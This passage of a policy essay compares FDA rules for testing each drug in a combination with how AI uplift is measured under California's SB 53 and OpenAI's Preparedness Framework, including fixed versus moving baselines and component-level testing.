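Some arms would use patients needlessly or harm them. If early studies suggest that one drug does nothing by itself, the FDA's draft allows three arms, presumably omitting the one that tests that drug alone. Since that drug alone should do no better than the standard treatment, the standard-treatment arm can replace the omitted arm in the comparison. If this assumption is wrong, the active drug's estimated contribution will include some of the other drug's effect.

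A company can also start with all the arms and drop those that look futile, if it sets the rules for doing so in advance. Or it can measure an early outcome, such as whether tumors shrink and for how long, instead of waiting for survival results. The FDA warns that a drug that shrinks tumors may not improve survival and could even shorten it. AI evaluators face the same problem when they use written answers in place of laboratory work.

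The draft gives the most space to data from outside the trial. A company may use patients from another study to supplement or replace a single-drug arm, and the case for this is better when the disease follows a predictable course and the combination is expected to have a large effect. The two groups of patients must be comparable, and the studies must assess outcomes in similar ways. The company also needs each patient's data, because the FDA generally treats published summaries as good only for generating hypotheses. But the draft later lists published summaries among the sources that can provide some evidence of contribution, so their status isn't entirely clear. *Stakeholders seek clarity from FDA on cancer drug combo guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that drugmakers and research advocacy groups asked the agency for more detail on how it will assess each drug and for a wider choice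 of data.

These conditions would be a good checklist for evaluators who want to borrow an arm from an earlier uplift trial. Anthropic's separate trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, for example, would have to meet them before anyone could use the results to compare the two models. The draft also favors outside data for a drug with a long record over outside data for a new one. In uplift studies, this would support borrowing the search-only arm, although the web changes faster than an old drug does.

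Mark Stewart of Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, told the trade publication Pink Sheet that factorial trials remain the gold standard under the FDA's cancer draft and that the agency has set a high bar for outside data. But the FDA accepted much less in an emergency for Inmazeb, Regeneron's mixture of three antibodies against Ebola. Pink Sheet reports that the antibodies could not be tested separately in patients, because the disease is so lethal and the virus might develop resistance. The FDA accepted nonclinical data on what each antibody contributes. Agent runs serve the same purpose in a staged AI evaluation. In its cancer draft, the FDA is cautious about such substitutes, since results before human testing don't necessarily predict what a drug does in patients.

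### "Materially contribute" in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates developers of "frontier models", which are AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

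Two exclusions concern what the model adds. The first covers information that the public can already get, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data), so the implied baseline is the web without any such model. In the earlier example of two equally good models that each raise success from 0 to 50 percent, neither developer can cite the other's chatbot as the existing source, so each model's full addition effect of 50 points counts.

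The second exclusion is for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. The natural reading is a removal effect, which depends on how likely the harm would have been with the same software and no model. But if the other software can include a rival model, each of the two equal models has a removal effect of zero, and both developers could claim that their model contributed nothing. A court or regulator might reject that argument, reasoning that a model that did the work contributed to the harm even if something else could have replaced it. SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute", so either reading is possible.

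The first exclusion has a different weakness, because it can apply to public information even if people don't find it. In the computer-based trial, novices with the web mostly failed at questions that novices with models answered correctly much more often. If the answers were online, a developer could argue that its model's help falls outside the law. The words "substantially similar form" limit this argument somewhat, since a dozen scattered papers are not much like a clear set of instructions.

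The definition changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version already had the words "materially contribute" but set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Another analysis, available from the California Legislature, lists later amendments that added exemptions, including one for information that a model outputs.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify how to measure one component's contribution. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.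 An evaluator can often defend several uplift figures for the same model, and it isn't clear whether publishing only the lowest would count as misleading.

### Baselines fixed in 2021 and 2024

Because the law lets developers set the thresholds, the comparison appears in company documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its formal framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) overlaps with it and is worded more precisely. It defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement.

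A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This is an addition effect with a fixed baseline, which excludes ChatGPT and its rivals because they came later. Suppose that 5 percent of novices would succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 30 percent with everything available now, including other companies' models, and 32 percent with the new model as well. The success rate with the new model is then 27 points above the 2021 baseline but 2 points above the rate with everything else available now.

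| Baseline | Success without the new model (%) | Success with it (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5 | 32 | 27 |
| Everything available now | 30 | 32 | 2 |

The moving baseline measures the change that a release would cause, but it misses the danger that builds up over a series of small improvements, a weakness OpenAI acknowledged in its gpt-oss study. The fixed baseline captures that danger, but the measured difference also includes progress that the new model had no part in. In time, nearly every new model will exceed the 2021 tools by a wide margin, including models that nobody would choose over those already on sale.

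A fixed baseline is also hard to build. Trial organizers can block chatbots and AI search summaries, as Active Site did, but they can't remove the papers, videos and laboratory products that have appeared since 2021. A control group recruited today probably does better than one from 2021 would have, so the trial would understate uplift over the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI doesn't specify in the threshold how much assistance is "meaningful" or which experiment would show it.

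OpenAI also uses the 2021 baseline to decide which kinds of risk to track. One of its five conditions is that the harm is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and without frontier AI. A harm also counts as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that a risk has to meet all five conditions before the framework applies to it. A danger that is hard to measure, for instance, would be excluded even if it were new and severe.

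For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. This is also an addition effect, but people's work habits and software have changed since then, so a comparison across years would count those changes as part of the model's effect.

The Critical levels mostly drop the comparison. In biology, a model can reach Critical by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to tools and equipment. In cybersecurity, one way to reach it is for "a tool-augmented model" to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Both thresholds apply to the whole system, so evaluators don't need to know how much of the work the tools did.

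OpenAI applied the cybersecurity threshold to its Astra model in September 2026. *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached Critical because "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An ablation would have been irrelevant because the threshold doesn't depend on how much the model contributes relative to its tools, though the result does depend on which tools the evaluators tried.

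These baselines may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't stop it from choosing an easier baseline.

| Rule | Comparison implied | Measure | Method named |
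|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on combination drugs | Combination against each drug alone | Removal effect | None |
| FDA draft on cancer drugs | The same, plus the standard treatment | Removal and addition effects | Randomized factorial trial (recommended) |
| SB 53, public information | Model against sources other than foundation models | Addition effect | None |
| SB 53, other software | Undefined | Removal effect, on one reading | None |
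| OpenAI, High in biology | Novice with the model against the tools of 2021 | Addition effect | No particular trial |
| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | Researchers with the model against 2024 | Addition effect | No particular trial |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | None | Threshold on the whole system | No particular trial |

### Proof by component or a limit on the whole

The best argument for measuring each component is that it shows where safeguards would be effective. A hacking program might break into 55 percent of test systems when a person operates it and 60 percent when any of ten language models does. A rule that flagged every AI system above 50 percent would flag all ten models. Restricting one model would change nothing, because the other nine could replace it, and restricting all ten would lower the success rate by only 5 percentage points. The program is the component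 that needs controlling, but showing this requires a test arm in which a person operates it without a model.

But attackers use the whole system, so the harm depends on what the whole system can do. The FDA's test rightly rejects a pill that contains two interchangeable drugs, since patients are better off without one of them. The same test, applied to two interchangeable models, would excuse both developers and leave the public exposed to both models.

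Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A drug company has to prove that its ingredient contributes, so a trial that is too small hurts the company. An AI developer benefits when a trial finds no contribution, which is more likely if the trial is too small. A regulator adapting the FDA's approach would therefore have to reverse the burden of proof and require the developer to show that the uplift is below a stated limit. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 participants, while ISIS-2 enrolled 17,187 patients to detect effects of 2 to 3 points. Active Site's trial found no detectable effect, but its interval for the ratio of success rates extends to 2.62. If the limit were a doubling of success, the trial would not have met it.

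A drug combination is also a fixed product whose drugs and doses the FDA knows, so four arms can cover every case that matters. SB 53's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for combination with other software, which the developer can't list in advance. A measurement made with today's tools may understate the model's contribution once someone builds a better tool, and no factorial design can include tools that don't exist yet.

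The FDA requires an application to sell a new drug combination to show both that the whole combination is safe and effective and that each drug contributes. AI evaluators could take the same two steps for different purposes. They would first test the strongest combination they can build, which needs only one arm, to decide whether safeguards are necessary. They would then run arms without the model, without search or with a rival model to help decide which component the safeguards should cover. Until those arms are finished, the developer can keep its own model restricted, since that is the one component it controls.
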